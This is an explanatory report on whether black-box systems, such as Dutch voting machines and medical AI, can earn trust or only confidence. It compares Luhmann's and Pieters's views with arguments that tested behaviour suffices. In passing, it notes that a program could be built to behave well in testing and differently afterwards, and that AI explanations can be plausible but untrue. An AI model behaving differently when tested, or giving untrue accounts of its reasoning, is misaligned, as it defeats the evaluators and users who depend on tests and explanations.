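# Whether a black box can earn trust or only confidence

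## What confidence, trust and a black box are

People rely every day on systems whose inner workings they have never seen. They draw cash from machines, vote on computers, and take advice from programs that suggest a diagnosis or a financial decision. Philosophers of technology and computer security researchers have asked whether such reliance amounts to trust, or whether a system has to show something of how it works before anyone can trust it. In *Explanation and Trust* (2010), Wolter Pieters, a security researcher at the University of Twente, considered electronic voting and artificial intelligence and argued that a closed system can gain confidence but not trust. He took both terms from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who used them more narrowly than everyday English does. The term "black box" also has two meanings, which people easily confuse.

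*Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009) describes how a Dutch voter cast her vote around 2000. She handed in her polling card, an official marked her name on a list, and she went to a voting machine with one button for each candidate. Most of these machines came from the company Nedap. They ran on a 1980s processor, stored each vote several times in arbitrary order, and produced no paper record. Officials could compare the votes per candidate with the votes per party and with the total, but the machine had already processed all of those figures. Only one outside body, the testing institute TNO, had the source code, and it did not publish its reports. The legal requirements of 1997 had 14 sections and specified a permitted failure rate of one in a million for storing votes, but they did not mention a recount.

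Hardly anyone objected. The main public worry was whether elderly people could work the buttons. In ordinary English we would probably say that the voter trusted the machine, but she almost certainly didn't trust it in Luhmann's sense.

### Familiarity, confidence and trust

In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, an essay first published in 1988, the German sociologist Luhmann (2000) separates the three concepts in its title, which earlier research had confused with one another and with hope, solidarity or a good opinion of politicians. He describes each as a type of "self-assurance", a way for people to settle what to expect of the world.

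Familiarity is the most basic of them. From birth, people draw distinctions and keep returning to the same side of each, which builds up a known world. Whatever lies beyond the horizon of that world stays opaque. Luhmann treats familiarity as an unavoidable fact of life, whereas trust is a solution to a particular kind of problem. Trust still depends on familiarity, so a change in people's surroundings can make it harder to give.

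The Dutch voting machine changed very little of what voters were used to. In *Acceptance of Voting Technology* (2006), Pieters points out that voters went to the same polling station and followed the same ritual, and that the machine's panel looked much like the old paper ballot. He offers this as one of several hypotheses for why the machines were introduced so quietly, but he had not tested it.

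Luhmann treats confidence as the normal case. People expect that politicians will try to avoid war and that cars will not suddenly leave the road and hit them on a Sunday walk. Either expectation could turn out to be wrong, but people mostly neglect that possibility, partly because it is rare and partly because they don't know what else they would do. Someone who gave up all such expectations would have nothing to replace them with and would live in permanent uncertainty.

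A person trusts when she sees that someone or something may let her down, and that she could avoid the risk, but chooses to go ahead. Luhmann's examples are buying a used car and hiring a babysitter. He adds that the possible damage must be greater than the advantage she seeks, a condition that summaries of the essay tend to leave out. If the damage is smaller, he thinks, she can simply calculate that going ahead is worthwhile, and she doesn't need trust. An election would easily meet this condition, since pressing a button saves a voter a minute or two, while a falsified count could put the wrong government in power.

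Luhmann has two tests for telling confidence from trust. The first is whether the person considers alternatives. Someone who leaves the house every morning without thinking of taking a weapon has confidence in the people she will meet. The second is what she blames when things go badly. If her confidence was misplaced, she blames something outside herself, such as a driver or the government, but if her trust was misplaced, she has to consider that the choice was hers, and she may regret it.

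Our voter had confidence rather than trust, because she passes neither test for trust. Her polling station had only one kind of machine, and she had presumably not thought of wanting another. If the count had turned out wrong, she would have blamed the ministry or the manufacturer.

Both tests concern how a person sees her situation. Luhmann accepts that a visit to the doctor can therefore be a case of unavoidable confidence in the medical system or of risky choice, depending on how the patient defines it. So we could never tell which attitude users have by inspecting the machine alone. We would need to know what they believe they could do instead.

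The tests can also give different results, or at least leave a case unclassified. A voter might have read about a flaw in the voting machine but live in a town that offers no other way to vote. She has thought about the harm, but she has no decision to make and nothing to regret. Luhmann writes that where nobody can opt out, there isn't even an occasion to decide about confidence, and one "can only feel unhappy and complain about it". Pieters restates the distinction and describes confidence as self-assurance "without knowing the risks or considering alternatives", which treats knowledge of the risks as a separate ingredient. Luhmann's own wording emphasizes the choice, which a person may lack even when she knows the risks.

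### Danger and risk

The question of blame depends on Luhmann's further distinction between risk and danger. A risk is possible harm that depends on what a person has decided, and a danger is possible harm that does not.

Suppose a voting program contains a fault with some fixed chance of spoiling the count. If every polling station in a town has only this machine, the fault is a danger to the voter. If she could use a paper ballot instead but chooses the machine because it is quicker, she is taking a risk, although the program and its chance of failure are the same. Luhmann says explicitly that the distinction does not depend on probability. In engineering, by contrast, "risk" usually means roughly the probability of a harm multiplied by its size.

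Luhmann's historical example of the same shift is the Last Judgement. In the Bible it comes as a surprise. In the late Middle Ages, under the influence of the confessional, people began to see it as the foreseeable result of how they had lived, so that a sinner put his own soul at risk. Luhmann notes that the word "risk" spread through the European languages from Italy and Spain only after the invention of printing.

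He is not quite consistent about whether doing nothing carries risk. At one point he writes that a person who refrains from action runs no risk, but near the end of the essay he counts damage that follows from an omission as risk too. The second version seems better, because a patient who decides against seeing a doctor has also made a choice that she may regret.

### How confidence turns into trust, and back

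Confidence and trust differ in how people see their options, so a change in those options, or only in what people believe about them, can turn one attitude into the other. Luhmann's main example is political. Citizens cannot step outside the state they live in, and their ordinary relation to it is confidence. Elections give them a choice, which can turn part of that confidence into trust, "at least if your party wins", as Luhmann puts it. People whose party lost live under a government they did not choose. If people come to believe that voting has no real influence on what politicians do, their trust becomes mere confidence again, even if the voting procedure has not changed.

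Using money involves both confidence and trust. People who take part in an economy show confidence when they accept coins and notes without deciding each time whether to accept them. Keeping the money instead of spending it, or choosing one investment over another, takes trust. Luhmann therefore rejects the idea that more confidence means less need for trust. A complex society may well need more confidence, so that people take part at all, and more trust, so that they use their opportunities.

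Losing confidence also does different damage from losing trust. People who lack confidence feel alienated and may retreat into smaller worlds of their own, while people who lack trust put off seeing the doctor or don't invest. Luhmann mentions wealthy Brazilians who put their money into superfluous apartment buildings for other wealthy Brazilians and none into industry. A loss of trust can also reduce confidence, because a system performs worse when nobody will take risks, and people then have less reason for confidence in it. Luhmann doesn't think this decline is automatic, since someone may have a low opinion of banks in general and still find that her own bank serves her well.

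Luhmann thought that both confidence and trust can collapse suddenly after what he calls symbolic events, such as the discovery that scientists have falsified their data. Schneier on Security's *How Cybersecurity Fears Affect Confidence in Voting Systems* (2025) describes a similar effect among people who had used electronic voting systems themselves. Firsthand experience made the threat personal, and news of a breach in some digital system can easily lead someone who has just voted on a touchscreen to doubt her own vote. In Luhmann's terms, she has begun to notice a possibility she used to neglect. Whether she moves on to trust or distrust should then depend on whether she also sees another way to vote.

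Morgner (2013), in *Trust and Confidence*, expects confidence to be tougher than that. He traces it to what Luhmann's earlier work called "system trust", and ties it to things that nobody can write to as they could to a firm, such as money, the law or the economy. Morgner argues that because confidence attaches to nothing in particular, it survives individual disappointments, while a single wrong can break trust in a person. Pieters expects nearly the reverse for technology. People who trust a system have already considered that it might fail and may tolerate a failure, whereas people who merely have confidence in it will probably not accept any. The two may be thinking of different objects, since a disappointment with a voting machine is much easier to pin down than one with "the economy". Neither offers a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

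Other writers use "confidence" and "trust" differently. Jacobs and Pieters report that some native English speakers would swap the two words, and Duenas-Cid (2024) calls Dutch machine voting a "previously trusted system" in *Trust and distrust in electoral technologies*. From here on, this report uses both words in Luhmann's senses, except where an author defines them otherwise, and uses "self-assurance" for both together.

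### Two meanings of "black box"

In engineering, a black box is something that people know by its inputs and outputs and not by its inner workings. The Nedap voting machine was a black box to millions of voters, who pressed a button and could not see what happened between then and the total at the end of the day. But whether something is a black box depends on who is examining it. TNO had the source code, so the machine was not a black box to the people who tested it there.

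The other sense comes from Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science. The introduction to his *Science in Action* (1987) is titled "Opening Pandora's Black Box", and two of his examples are the double helix of DNA, which scientists once fought over, and a computer, which engineers laboured over. Users later took both for granted. His *Pandora's Hope* (1999), as reproduced on the web page *Black boxing*, defines blackboxing as "the way scientific and technical work is made invisible by its own success". While a machine runs well, its users attend to what goes in and what comes out and forget the rest, so success makes technology more opaque even if nobody keeps its workings secret.

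A black box can also hide more than the inside of a device. Latour describes the world as networks of "actants", his word for anything that takes part in an action, human or not. Pieters picks out three processes in these networks. Actants can join into a composite that people treat as one actor, as when a government and a manufacturer together answer for the security of a voting machine. Joining changes what each actant can do and intends to do, which Latour calls translation (a man with a gun has possibilities that neither the man nor the gun has alone). Actants can also delegate a task, as a town does when it uses a speed bump to enforce a speed limit. When all of this works smoothly, people see only "the voting system" and not the officials, rules, suppliers and equipment that make it up.

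A box in this second sense need not contain any machinery. Pieters writes that paper voting could be the "blacker box" of the two. This is quite plausible in Latour's sense, because the network around paper voting, including its risks and security measures, has had a long time to become hidden. It would not be true in the engineer's sense, since a ballot paper contains no hidden program.

The Dutch polling station shows what such a network can contain. Jacobs and Pieters describe polling cards that were mailed out using local citizen registers, and identity checks that, by general impression, hardly ever took place. A voter could give her vote to someone else by signing the card, and the proxy was not registered. Some people had collected such votes, especially in local elections, and the authorities reduced the limit to two per person. An election could go wrong through any of these arrangements,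 but a voter using a pencil would have had little reason to think about them.

Pieters had argued in 2006 that paper voting is too complicated for the average citizen to grasp, contrary to the common idea that everyone understands it. He thought it seems evident because it has been blackboxed. People examine how it works only when an election goes wrong. For a long time it was also the only way to vote, so people's reliance on it was largely confidence. Blackboxing and confidence support each other here, because people don't think to compare a system they no longer notice with alternatives, and without a comparison few have reason to look inside it.

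In the same paper, Pieters wrote that electronic voting had not yet been blackboxed, because its weaknesses were being discussed openly. This fits the international debate of the time, but it fits less well with the Dutch machines of the 1990s, which almost nobody discussed. That may be because, as Pieters himself hypothesized, the Dutch saw the machines as an automated version of their existing procedure and carried their confidence over. If so, the machine joined a network that people had already stopped noticing, and for about a decade it was a black box in both senses.

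The two senses need separate remedies. Publishing the source code would have let anyone who could read it inspect the machine, but the polling cards and proxy votes would have stayed as obscure as before. A public dispute about elections can draw attention back to the whole network while the code stays secret. Below, "black box" on its own has the engineer's meaning, and "blackboxing" refers to Latour's process.

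## The argument that a closed system can gain only confidence

Pieters makes his claim about black boxes in both the engineer's sense and Latour's. He set it out in a 2010 report and published the study in 2011 as an article in *Ethics and Information Technology*.

The argument goes back to a puzzle in Pieters's 2006 paper about how computer scientists use the word "trust". He had read an article on election security in which Evans and Paul seemed to want both more trust and less. In a section on increasing trust, they recommended letting voters physically check what the machine had recorded, because this would decrease the trust that voters had to place in the software.

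Security researchers call a component "trusted" if its failure would harm the users who depend on it, and they want as few such components as possible. Psychologists and marketers want people to trust the whole system. Pieters used Luhmann's terms to distinguish these two meanings of trust. Security researchers try to minimize something close to confidence, because users depend on the component whether or not they have assessed it. An election needs trust in Luhmann's sense. On this reading, Evans and Paul were consistent, because a voter who can check the record needs less confidence in the software and has better grounds for trusting the election.

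### The steps

Pieters does not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. To trust a system, a person must decide to rely on it after weighing its risks and comparing it with alternatives.
2. To weigh the risks and compare the alternatives, she must see something of how the system works inside.
3. A closed system, or anyone who speaks for it, can explain only its outside: what goes in, what comes out, and why the results are good.
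4. So a closed system can gain confidence but not trust.
5. Opening the system shows part of its workings and so part of its risks. The user gives up her confidence and may come to trust the system, but she may also come to distrust it.
6. So if people are going to demand trust, designers have to build the system in such a way that someone can open it. This is what he calls design for transparency.

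Pieters counts a network as a black box if it can answer only questions of justification, so what a closed system can explain is more or less a matter of definition. His claim that weighing risks requires seeing inside the system is much easier to deny, and he defends it only briefly. He writes that it is "easily argued" that black boxes are not trustworthy, because people who compare two alternatives need to see the properties of both. But some properties are visible from outside. A town choosing between two sealed voting machines could compare their prices, speeds and breakdown rates.

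He has a better reason where security is concerned. A system that produces acceptable results may still be insecure, because intruders may have changed the results unnoticed. In the 2006 paper, Pieters had distinguished a safe system, which does little harm when it fails in normal circumstances, from a secure one, which does little harm when someone tries to make it fail in the worst possible way. Twenty uneventful elections are decent evidence that a voting machine is safe but poor evidence that it is secure, because an attacker may not have tried yet or may have succeeded quietly. So there is a good case for looking inside a voting machine. This reason applies less easily to a program that suggests diagnoses, since a doctor will often find out later whether the patient had the disease.

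Pieters's definition of trust may also contain some of his conclusion. In a chapter from the same year, *Verifiability of Electronic Voting* (Pieters, 2010), he describes trust as relying on something that one "does understand and has consciously chosen". If trust requires understanding by definition, it follows almost at once that nobody can trust a black box. Luhmann, however, didn't require understanding. On his account, the buyer of a used car has to see that the car may turn out to be bad and that she could walk away, but she doesn't have to know how the gearbox works. Someone could therefore accept everything Luhmann wrote and still think that having a choice matters more than inspecting the system.

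Other people are also an awkward case for the argument. Pieters remarks in a footnote, without developing the point, that the human mind is more of a black box than a computer, which we built ourselves, yet we apparently don't trust computers more for that reason. But if closed things can't gain trust, it is hard to see how a babysitter could. In the 2006 paper, Pieters writes that the risks of human procedures are relatively easy to understand because we know how people function, or at least think we do. This suggests a weaker claim, that trusting something requires a usable idea of how it might fail. A person can get that idea about a babysitter from a lifetime among people, but with an unfamiliar machine she may have to get it from someone who has looked inside. The weaker claim seems more plausible than the original, although it makes opening the system only one of several possible routes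 to trust.

Even successfully opening a closed system reveals only some of its risks. Pieters points out that experts thought the Needham–Schroeder protocol, a small security protocol, was correct for 17 years before someone broke it. He concludes that experts, like everyone else, have only perceptions of a system's security, not access to its "actual" security. Their perceptions depend on their tools, which have limits. So a user who has been through the steps above will trust the examined parts as far as the examination went, and will still depend on confidence for the rest.

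### Two kinds of explanation

Whether a system stays closed depends partly on how people answer questions about it. For his account of these answers, Pieters borrowed from research on case-based reasoning, a type of expert system that looks up similar problems in its memory and adapts their solutions. Sørmo and colleagues, and Roth-Berghofer and Cassens, had listed five goals that an explanation in such a system can have:

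- justification, or why the answer is a good one;
- transparency, or how the system reached it;
- relevance, or why the system is asking the user a particular question;
- conceptualization, or what a term means;
- learning, or teaching the user about the field.

He treats relevance as a special kind of justification and sets the last two aside because they are close to instruction. This leaves justification and transparency.

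From these he derives two kinds of explanation. An explanation-for-confidence makes the user comfortable with the system by describing it from the outside. In electronic voting, an official might say that the machines produce results faster, that they are more accurate than paper, or that an accreditation body has tested them. An explanation-for-trust describes the system's inner workings, such as the measures that protect the votes. The most detailed version would include the source code.

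In the example of the accreditation body, the testers may well have opened the machine, but the voter has only their word for it. The machine is as closed to her as before, and she has gained only a reason not to worry about it.

Pieters compares the two kinds of explanation with a distinction from the philosophy of science between how a scientist arrived at a theory (the context of discovery) and the grounds on which others should accept it (the context of justification). A chemist may have thought of a structure in a dream and still have excellent evidence for it. Similarly, an expert system might give good reasons for a diagnosis that have little to do with how it reached the diagnosis, and a user who hears only the reasons cannot tell whether the system actually used them.

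### Explanation trees

One answer often leads to another question. Pieters represents this with explanation trees, with the first question as the root and follow-up questions as branches. In his introductory example, a wife tells her husband that she took the bus because it was raining and she didn't have an umbrella. He can then ask why it was raining, or why she had no umbrella.

Pieters modelled his explanation trees on attack trees, which security researchers use to map the ways of breaking into a system. The explainer has to deal with every branch at an AND point but only one at an OR point. A voter who asks how the system protects the election probably needs an AND. The 2006 paper separates the private effects of voting (whether my own vote stays secret) from the public effects (whether the total is right), and Pieters expects that people who are satisfied about the total may still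 lack confidence in a system if they doubt that their own vote is secret. He also adapts the idea of a successful "attack" to define failure as the system being unable to give the user enough information.

His tree for information security starts with transparency. The user asks how the system is protected. The system can only refer her to the designer, who lists the measures. She may then ask why he chose them, and he names the attacks they prevent. For the Dutch machine from the 1990s, one measure would have been to store votes in arbitrary order, and the reason would presumably have been to stop anyone from matching them to the order in which people came in.

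The tree for an expert system starts with justification. Suppose a program suggests that a patient has pneumonia. The doctor asks why, and the program cites the fever and the X-ray. If this satisfies her, she stops there and the program stays closed. If she suspects an error, she asks how it reached its conclusion, and it describes its steps, perhaps by showing which earlier cases it retrieved and how it adapted them. Pieters writes that the issue is now trust instead of confidence. She can then ask why the program uses these steps and not others. It can answer only if the designer supplied the answer in advance, for instance in a help function. Otherwise it refers her to the designer, who says that he followed the method of a certain paper.

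In Pieters's analysis, the two trees put the questions in opposite orders. People in security first ask how, then ask why if the answer doesn't satisfy them, while people in AI first ask why, then ask how if they have doubts. The orders seem to differ because a voter cannot see from the result whether anyone has tampered with it, so she has to start with how it was protected, whereas a doctor can start by judging the advice on its merits. Historically, though, explanations of how came first in AI. Early expert systems printed traces of their reasoning because that was easiest to do, and explanations of why came later because they required a judgement about what to leave out.

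The trees also show that justification is less closely tied to confidence than the two definitions suggest. When the designer of the voting system explains that his measures protect against certain attacks, he is giving a justification, but he is also telling the voter what could go wrong, which she needs to know to weigh the risks. A "why" explanation given after the system has been opened can therefore do as much for trust as a "how" explanation. More accurately, an explanation serves trust if it tells the user something about how the system could fail, whether it answers "why" or "how".

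The second tree may be impossible to complete for newer AI systems. Pieters was writing about expert systems, and he assumed that we know more about how they work than about how people work, because we designed them. *Artificial agents' explainability to support trust* (Papagni, de Pagter and colleagues, 2022) notes that the decisions of deep-learning models are becoming harder to follow, even for their programmers. The designer of such a model could still name the paper whose method he used, but he may have no good answer in the middle of the tree, where the user wants to know which steps led the model to a particular decision.

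### Handing over the task of explaining

In both trees, someone other than the system has to answer some of the questions. Pieters uses the term "explanation program" for what a person, organization or machine is able and willing to explain, and he argues that this changes when several of them work together. A government that runs elections by itself can publish whatever it likes about them, but if it buys machines from a commercial manufacturer, it may no longer be able to reveal the source code.

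Delegating the explanation to another party has a similar effect. The new explainer has different interests and a different understanding of the problem. An expert system that explains its own decisions, for instance, contains less knowledge of the world than its designer has. The party who delegates no longer needs to understand the matter and relies on the explainer instead, which Pieters describes as exchanging one's own trust for confidence.

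Pieters accepts this. In 2006, he wrote that society is too complex for everyone to understand all the risks, and that there should be a balance between the trust of experts, who have analysed the system, and the confidence of the public. He left open how to establish that balance. His position is therefore less demanding than the slogan that black boxes cannot gain trust. He wants somebody to have weighed the risks, and he wants the public's confidence to depend in some way on what that person found, but he doesn't expect every voter to read source code.

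The public cannot easily tell whether experts have grounds to trust the system. The testers at TNO had seen the source code of the Dutch voting machines, so in a sense there was expert trust behind the voters' confidence, but nobody else could read their reports. Pieters thought secrecy would probably erode confidence in the long run. If the design is secret, an employee of the manufacturer could change the software fairly easily. Experts will notice this sooner or later, and the public tends to hear about it from them.

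Viganò and Magazzeni (2018), in *Explainable Security*, take up Pieters's two kinds of explanation and argue that the subject is more complex than he made it. Besides users and designers, they consider explanations for analysts who test the system, defenders who react to attacks, and attackers who want to know why their last attempt failed. Pieters mentions the dispute about whether publishing security measures helps attackers or improves the measures through public scrutiny, but he doesn't take a side. If publication does help attackers, opening a system changes its risks as well as revealing them, and the numbered version of the argument doesn't account for this.

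### Too little and too much detail

An explanation can also fail because it gives the wrong level of detail. Pieters summarizes this in a table with four levels. The examples below are his, except for the first.

| Level of detail | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | The explanation fails | An official says that the machines are fine and gives no reason |
| Low (why?) | Explanation-for-confidence, by justification | An accreditation body has approved the machines |
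| High (how?) | Explanation-for-trust, by transparency | The designers describe the measures that protect the votes |
| Too high | The explanation fails | A member of the general public receives the source code |

The right level depends on what the user wants. Learning that an accreditation body has approved the machines may reassure someone who just wants to vote, but it doesn't help someone comparing machines with paper. An expert system might also give too much detail, printing its complete reasoning when the user wanted only a few indications that the advice was sound. Pieters thinks that this could even lower her confidence, presumably because it draws her attention to all the places where the reasoning could have gone wrong. There is a little evidence for a related worry. *Verifiability of Electronic Voting* reports that in a trial of RIES, a Dutch internet voting system, the procedure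 for verifying votes was so difficult that it reduced voters' trust, and the developers simplified it before the election.

A single scale from low to high does not quite fit Pieters's own account, because the kind of explanation and the amount of detail can vary separately. "The machine prints your vote on paper and you can read it before you leave" is short, but it explains to the voter how the system protects her. A two-hundred-page report certifying that a machine meets each legal requirement could explain nothing about how the machine works. Pieters more or less acknowledges this distinction when he concludes that an explanation should have both the right goal and the right amount of information.

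The right amount of explanation also differs from person to person. Viganò and Magazzeni observe that an analyst needs the specification or code to test anything, while a user needs to know how to use the system securely. They add that a useful explanation should cover which attackers the designers had in mind, since a system may be secure against outsiders but not against its own staff. This would be worth telling a voter, who needs no technical knowledge to follow it.

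### When a system can stay closed, and when it closes again

Pieters writes that a closed AI system is not necessarily a problem, because users who have confidence in its decisions may not be interested in how it works. He thinks they need transparency only when they suspect that something is wrong, and that an explanation-for-trust is useful only if they have alternatives. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) similarly concludes from Luhmann's definition of risk that someone who doesn't make the decision isn't taking a risk. So the argument shows at most that a closed system will be unable to meet a demand for trust if users make one.

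This concession is weaker than it looks because confident users are not looking for problems, so something has to disturb them before they ask how the system works. A crash would disturb them, but a wrong diagnosis might not if both the diagnosis and the reasons given for it sound right. Papagni and colleagues describe the same pattern among users of artificial agents, who grow confident in an agent that proves reliable and may not question how it makes decisions until it behaves unexpectedly. They also warn that an explanation can be plausible but untrue. If both points are correct, users' confidence is a poor guide to which AI systems can safely stay closed, at least where mistakes are hard to spot.

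The two accounts differ about whether confidence or trust comes first. For Pieters, people normally start with confidence, and trust becomes an issue when problems or alternatives appear. Papagni and colleagues begin with a person who meets an agent for the first time and has no record to go by. She has to choose to believe that it will perform well, which they count as trust, and experience later turns this into confidence. Which order is right probably depends on whether the system replaces something people already relied on without thinking, as the Dutch voting machine did and a new robot in someone's house would not.

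Pieters does not expect an open system to stay open. For electronic voting to overcome its problems with trust, he suggests, its supporters would have to bring new parties into the network, including the pressure groups that had criticized it. These parties could help answer the questions that remained in the explanation tree. Once they trusted the project, the wider public could have confidence in it. Electronic voting would then become a black box in Latour's sense, and its details would disappear from view again. He expects the same of expert systems if they ever create as much confidence as people do.

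To a voter, a system that was opened and has closed again may look just like one that nobody ever opened, since in both cases she presses a button and thinks no more of it. But critics have looked inside the first system and its designers have answers ready, so anyone who becomes suspicious can go back through their explanations. This may not remain true as the software changes and the people who examined it move on.

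### Reliable and trustworthy systems

In the 2006 paper, a system must be reliable to gain confidence and trustworthy to gain trust. People can use a reliable system without having to worry about the details. With a trustworthy system, they can assess the risks and still want to use it afterwards. For Pieters, whether a system is reliable or trustworthy also depends on people's relation to it and the tools they have for judging it.

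Pieters thought computers were more reliable than people. He called a computer program a "congealed procedure" because someone has fixed every step in advance. It makes fewer errors and nobody can talk it into bending the rules, but it is harder to understand and cannot adapt when something unforeseen happens. Procedures that people carry out have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Pieters concluded that automation tends to turn public trust into public confidence. If so, buying better machines may not increase trust in elections.

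He also predicted that trust would be harder to gain than confidence, because people assess the risks before they give it and may decide against the system. But trust should be easier to keep, since people who give it have already considered that the system might fail. A designer who aims for confidence instead has an easier start, but then faces the greater difficulty for as long as the system is in use.

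Pieters had no data on this, and it probably needs a qualification. A voter who has accepted that a machine may break down on election day and send everyone back to paper will take such a breakdown calmly. But her assessment will help her little if she learns that the manufacturer could read her vote, because she hadn't considered that possibility. Trust should survive the failures that people had considered, and perhaps similar ones. So it again matters what an explanation-for-trust contains. If it mentions only the harmless risks, a serious problem would shake users' trust about as easily as if they had never looked at the risks at all.

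### A worked example of inspection

Pieters gives no numbers for what happens when someone opens a system, so this report uses its own example with invented figures. Suppose a user thinks a system is 90% likely to be sound and 10% likely to have a serious flaw. Suppose also that an inspection would find 80% of serious flaws and never raise a false alarm.

The inspection has an 8% chance (0.10 × 0.80) of finding a flaw, in which case the user's belief that the system is sound drops to zero. It has a 92% chance of finding nothing, either because the system is sound (90%) or because the inspection missed a flaw (2%). Her belief then rises to 0.90 / 0.92, or about 98%. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.92 × 0.978 + 0.08 × 0 = 0.90, the same as her belief before the inspection.

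If the user reasons consistently, the average would stay the same with any other figures, so she can never expect a look inside to leave her more assured on balance. A company could guarantee that openness would raise its users' belief in the product only by choosing what to show them or relying on them to reason badly.

Inspection is still useful to her because she can act on the result. If she is willing to use the system only when she is at least 95% sure of it, she will refuse while it is closed. If someone inspects it, there is a 92% chance that she will use it and an 8% chance that she will have a definite reason not to.

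Suppose a user has never considered that the system might fail and behaves as if she were 100% sure of it. An inspection can't raise her assurance. If it finds a flaw, she loses all of it. If it finds nothing, she may still drop to 98%, because she has now heard what the inspectors were looking for and knows that they could have missed it. This illustrates fairly well what Pieters means when he writes that opening a black box trades confidence for "(possible) trust". The user is certain to lose some confidence, and what replaces it depends on what is inside the box.

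But a belief of 98% is not yet trust. If the user has no alternative to the system, she has only learned more about a danger she can't avoid. Pieters warned in 2006 that exposing risks to people who see no alternatives may simply destroy their confidence. Her belief would rise to 98% whether she read the code herself or heard the result from a testing institute she believed, although for Pieters the system would still be closed to her in the second case. A long enough record of good performance could raise her belief just as far without anyone looking inside.

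The example also oversimplifies flaws. In it, a system is either sound or unsound, and finding one flaw settles the question. Real inspections tend to reveal several weaknesses, some serious and some tolerable, and a user may read the list and decide to accept them. The calculation doesn't include that decision, but for Pieters it is what makes a system trustworthy and why he expects trust to survive a failure.

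## The view that tested behaviour is enough for trust

In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) disputes the common claim that people have to see how an AI system works before they can trust it. His examples include doctors, who read electrocardiograms without knowing how the machine produces them, and heart patients with a new pacemaker, who check their pulse for a while and then gradually stop. If he is right, Pieters was wrong to think that weighing a system's risks requires looking inside it.

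Defenders of this view want extensive testing rather than a manufacturer's word that a system works. Poss (2018), in *Optimizing for confidence*, calls relying on the manufacturer's word "correctness by fiat", and his example is manufacturers who simply declared that their voting machines met the regulations. The defenders also use "trust" more loosely than Luhmann does. They mostly mean a well-founded expectation that a system will do its job, whether or not the person could have chosen something else.

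### What someone can learn by running a system

Shen treats an AI system as a tool that turns input data into output data. If we count any random numbers it uses as part of the input, the same input always gives the same output. When people trust one another, they care about goodwill and integrity as well as ability and predictability. But Shen thinks a tool has no goodwill or integrity to assess, so only its behaviour matters.

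Shen uses a "trust contract" to set out the behaviour the user wants. The contract specifies the data on which the system will work, the tasks that measure its behaviour on those data, and a rule that turns the measurements into success or failure. For a program that looks for pneumonia, the data might be next year's chest X-rays from one hospital, the task might be to count the cases it misses, and the rule might require it to miss fewer than 2%. Shen defines the program's trustworthiness as P(S = 1 | B), the probability that it fulfils the contract (S = 1) given the available evidence (B).

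Shen calls the items of evidence "behaviour certificates". Each one pairs an observation with a conclusion about behaviour, for example that the program missed 1% of pneumonias in a large sample from hospital A and will therefore miss about 1% there in future. He grades certificates by how well the conclusion follows from the observation, how relevant it is to the contract, and how easily people can understand it. Concluding from the same sample that the program will do equally well at hospital B would get a poor grade, and he notes that this was a common mistake with early medical systems.

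His argument about black boxes uses a ladder of access:

- Level 0: the person does not know that the system exists.
- Level 1: she knows about it but can run it only to a limited extent.
- Level 2: she can run it at will, on any data, but cannot see inside.
- Level 3: she can run it at will and see inside.

Whether a system fulfils its contract is a fact about its behaviour, and someone at level 2 can measure its behaviour on any task. Level 2 is therefore sufficient, and the view inside the system that level 3 adds is unnecessary. Shen also imagines someone who can study the inside of a system but not run it. That person might work out how a short program behaves, but with a long one would be in the same position as the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned readers about bugs in code that he had proved correct but never tried. Some programs even behave in ways that nobody can work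 out without running them. Shen therefore concludes that interpretability alone isn't sufficient.

Shen qualifies his title's claim that black-box interaction is "necessary and sufficient". He admits that inside knowledge alone can be enough when both the system and the contract are simple, so running the system is not always necessary. Running it is sufficient "in principle", though it may take enormous effort. If the tester has plenty of the data that the system will later process, she can measure its performance directly. Otherwise she has to infer it from other data, and Shen's definitions don't guarantee that she will infer it correctly.

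Few users reach level 2 anyway. The Dutch voter pressed a button once per election, which put her at level 1, and a patient may not even know that a program has looked at her X-ray. Both depend on certificates that others produce. Shen accepts this and compares developers to lawyers who present the evidence and users to a jury. But lawyers face an opponent in court, and Shen doesn't say who would oppose an AI company.

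Shen accepts that looking inside a system can be useful. He mentions an image classifier that recognized chocolate sauce by the spoons in the picture. Anyone who learns this can predict, with hardly any test data, that the classifier will fail on sauce without a spoon. He thinks inside knowledge is better at revealing faults than at showing that there are none. This seems to me to concede a good deal, because someone weighing a system's risks is mainly looking for ways it could fail.

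His case against relying on explanations is stronger. An explanation of a complicated model can be wrong, so the user also has to decide whether to trust the explanation. If a closed system fulfils the contract more often than an open one, it is hard to see why a patient should prefer the open one.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar case from medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. London adds that medical theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, so a good account of why a treatment should work is weaker evidence than a careful trial showing that it does. He concludes that requiring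 systems to be explainable, even when that makes them less accurate, could harm patients.

Shen also compares reading a model's internals to judging a drug by theory, and points out that medicine made randomized trials its gold standard. The comparison shows that we can have good grounds for relying on something without knowing how it works, but not that any good record is enough. London doesn't claim that it is, and wants regulators to limit a system to the specific tasks for which it has been validated.

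The comparison with drugs also leaves out some differences. Next year's aspirin will contain the same molecule as this year's, while a developer can change a program overnight. A developer could also design a program to behave well during testing and differently afterwards, which nobody does with a molecule. Doctors who don't know how a drug works still know quite a lot about the body, which helps them guess where problems may appear.

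### Reliable processes

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek turned the idea into a theory of knowledge. They started from a problem the philosopher Paul Humphreys raised about computer simulations. A process is "epistemically opaque" to a person if she doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result, and "essentially" opaque if no human could know them. Most large simulations are essentially opaque because they have too many steps. If justification required checking each step, nobody would be justified in believing the results of these simulations.

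Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, defend a version of reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good too, while a good cup from a bad machine is just luck. Their version, "computational reliabilism", holds that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is a reliable process, even if they can't follow its steps.

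They then need a way to tell which simulations are reliable, and they name four sources of evidence:

- verification and validation: verification checks that the program solves the intended equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements;
- robustness analysis, which compares different models of the same thing;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
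- expert knowledge.

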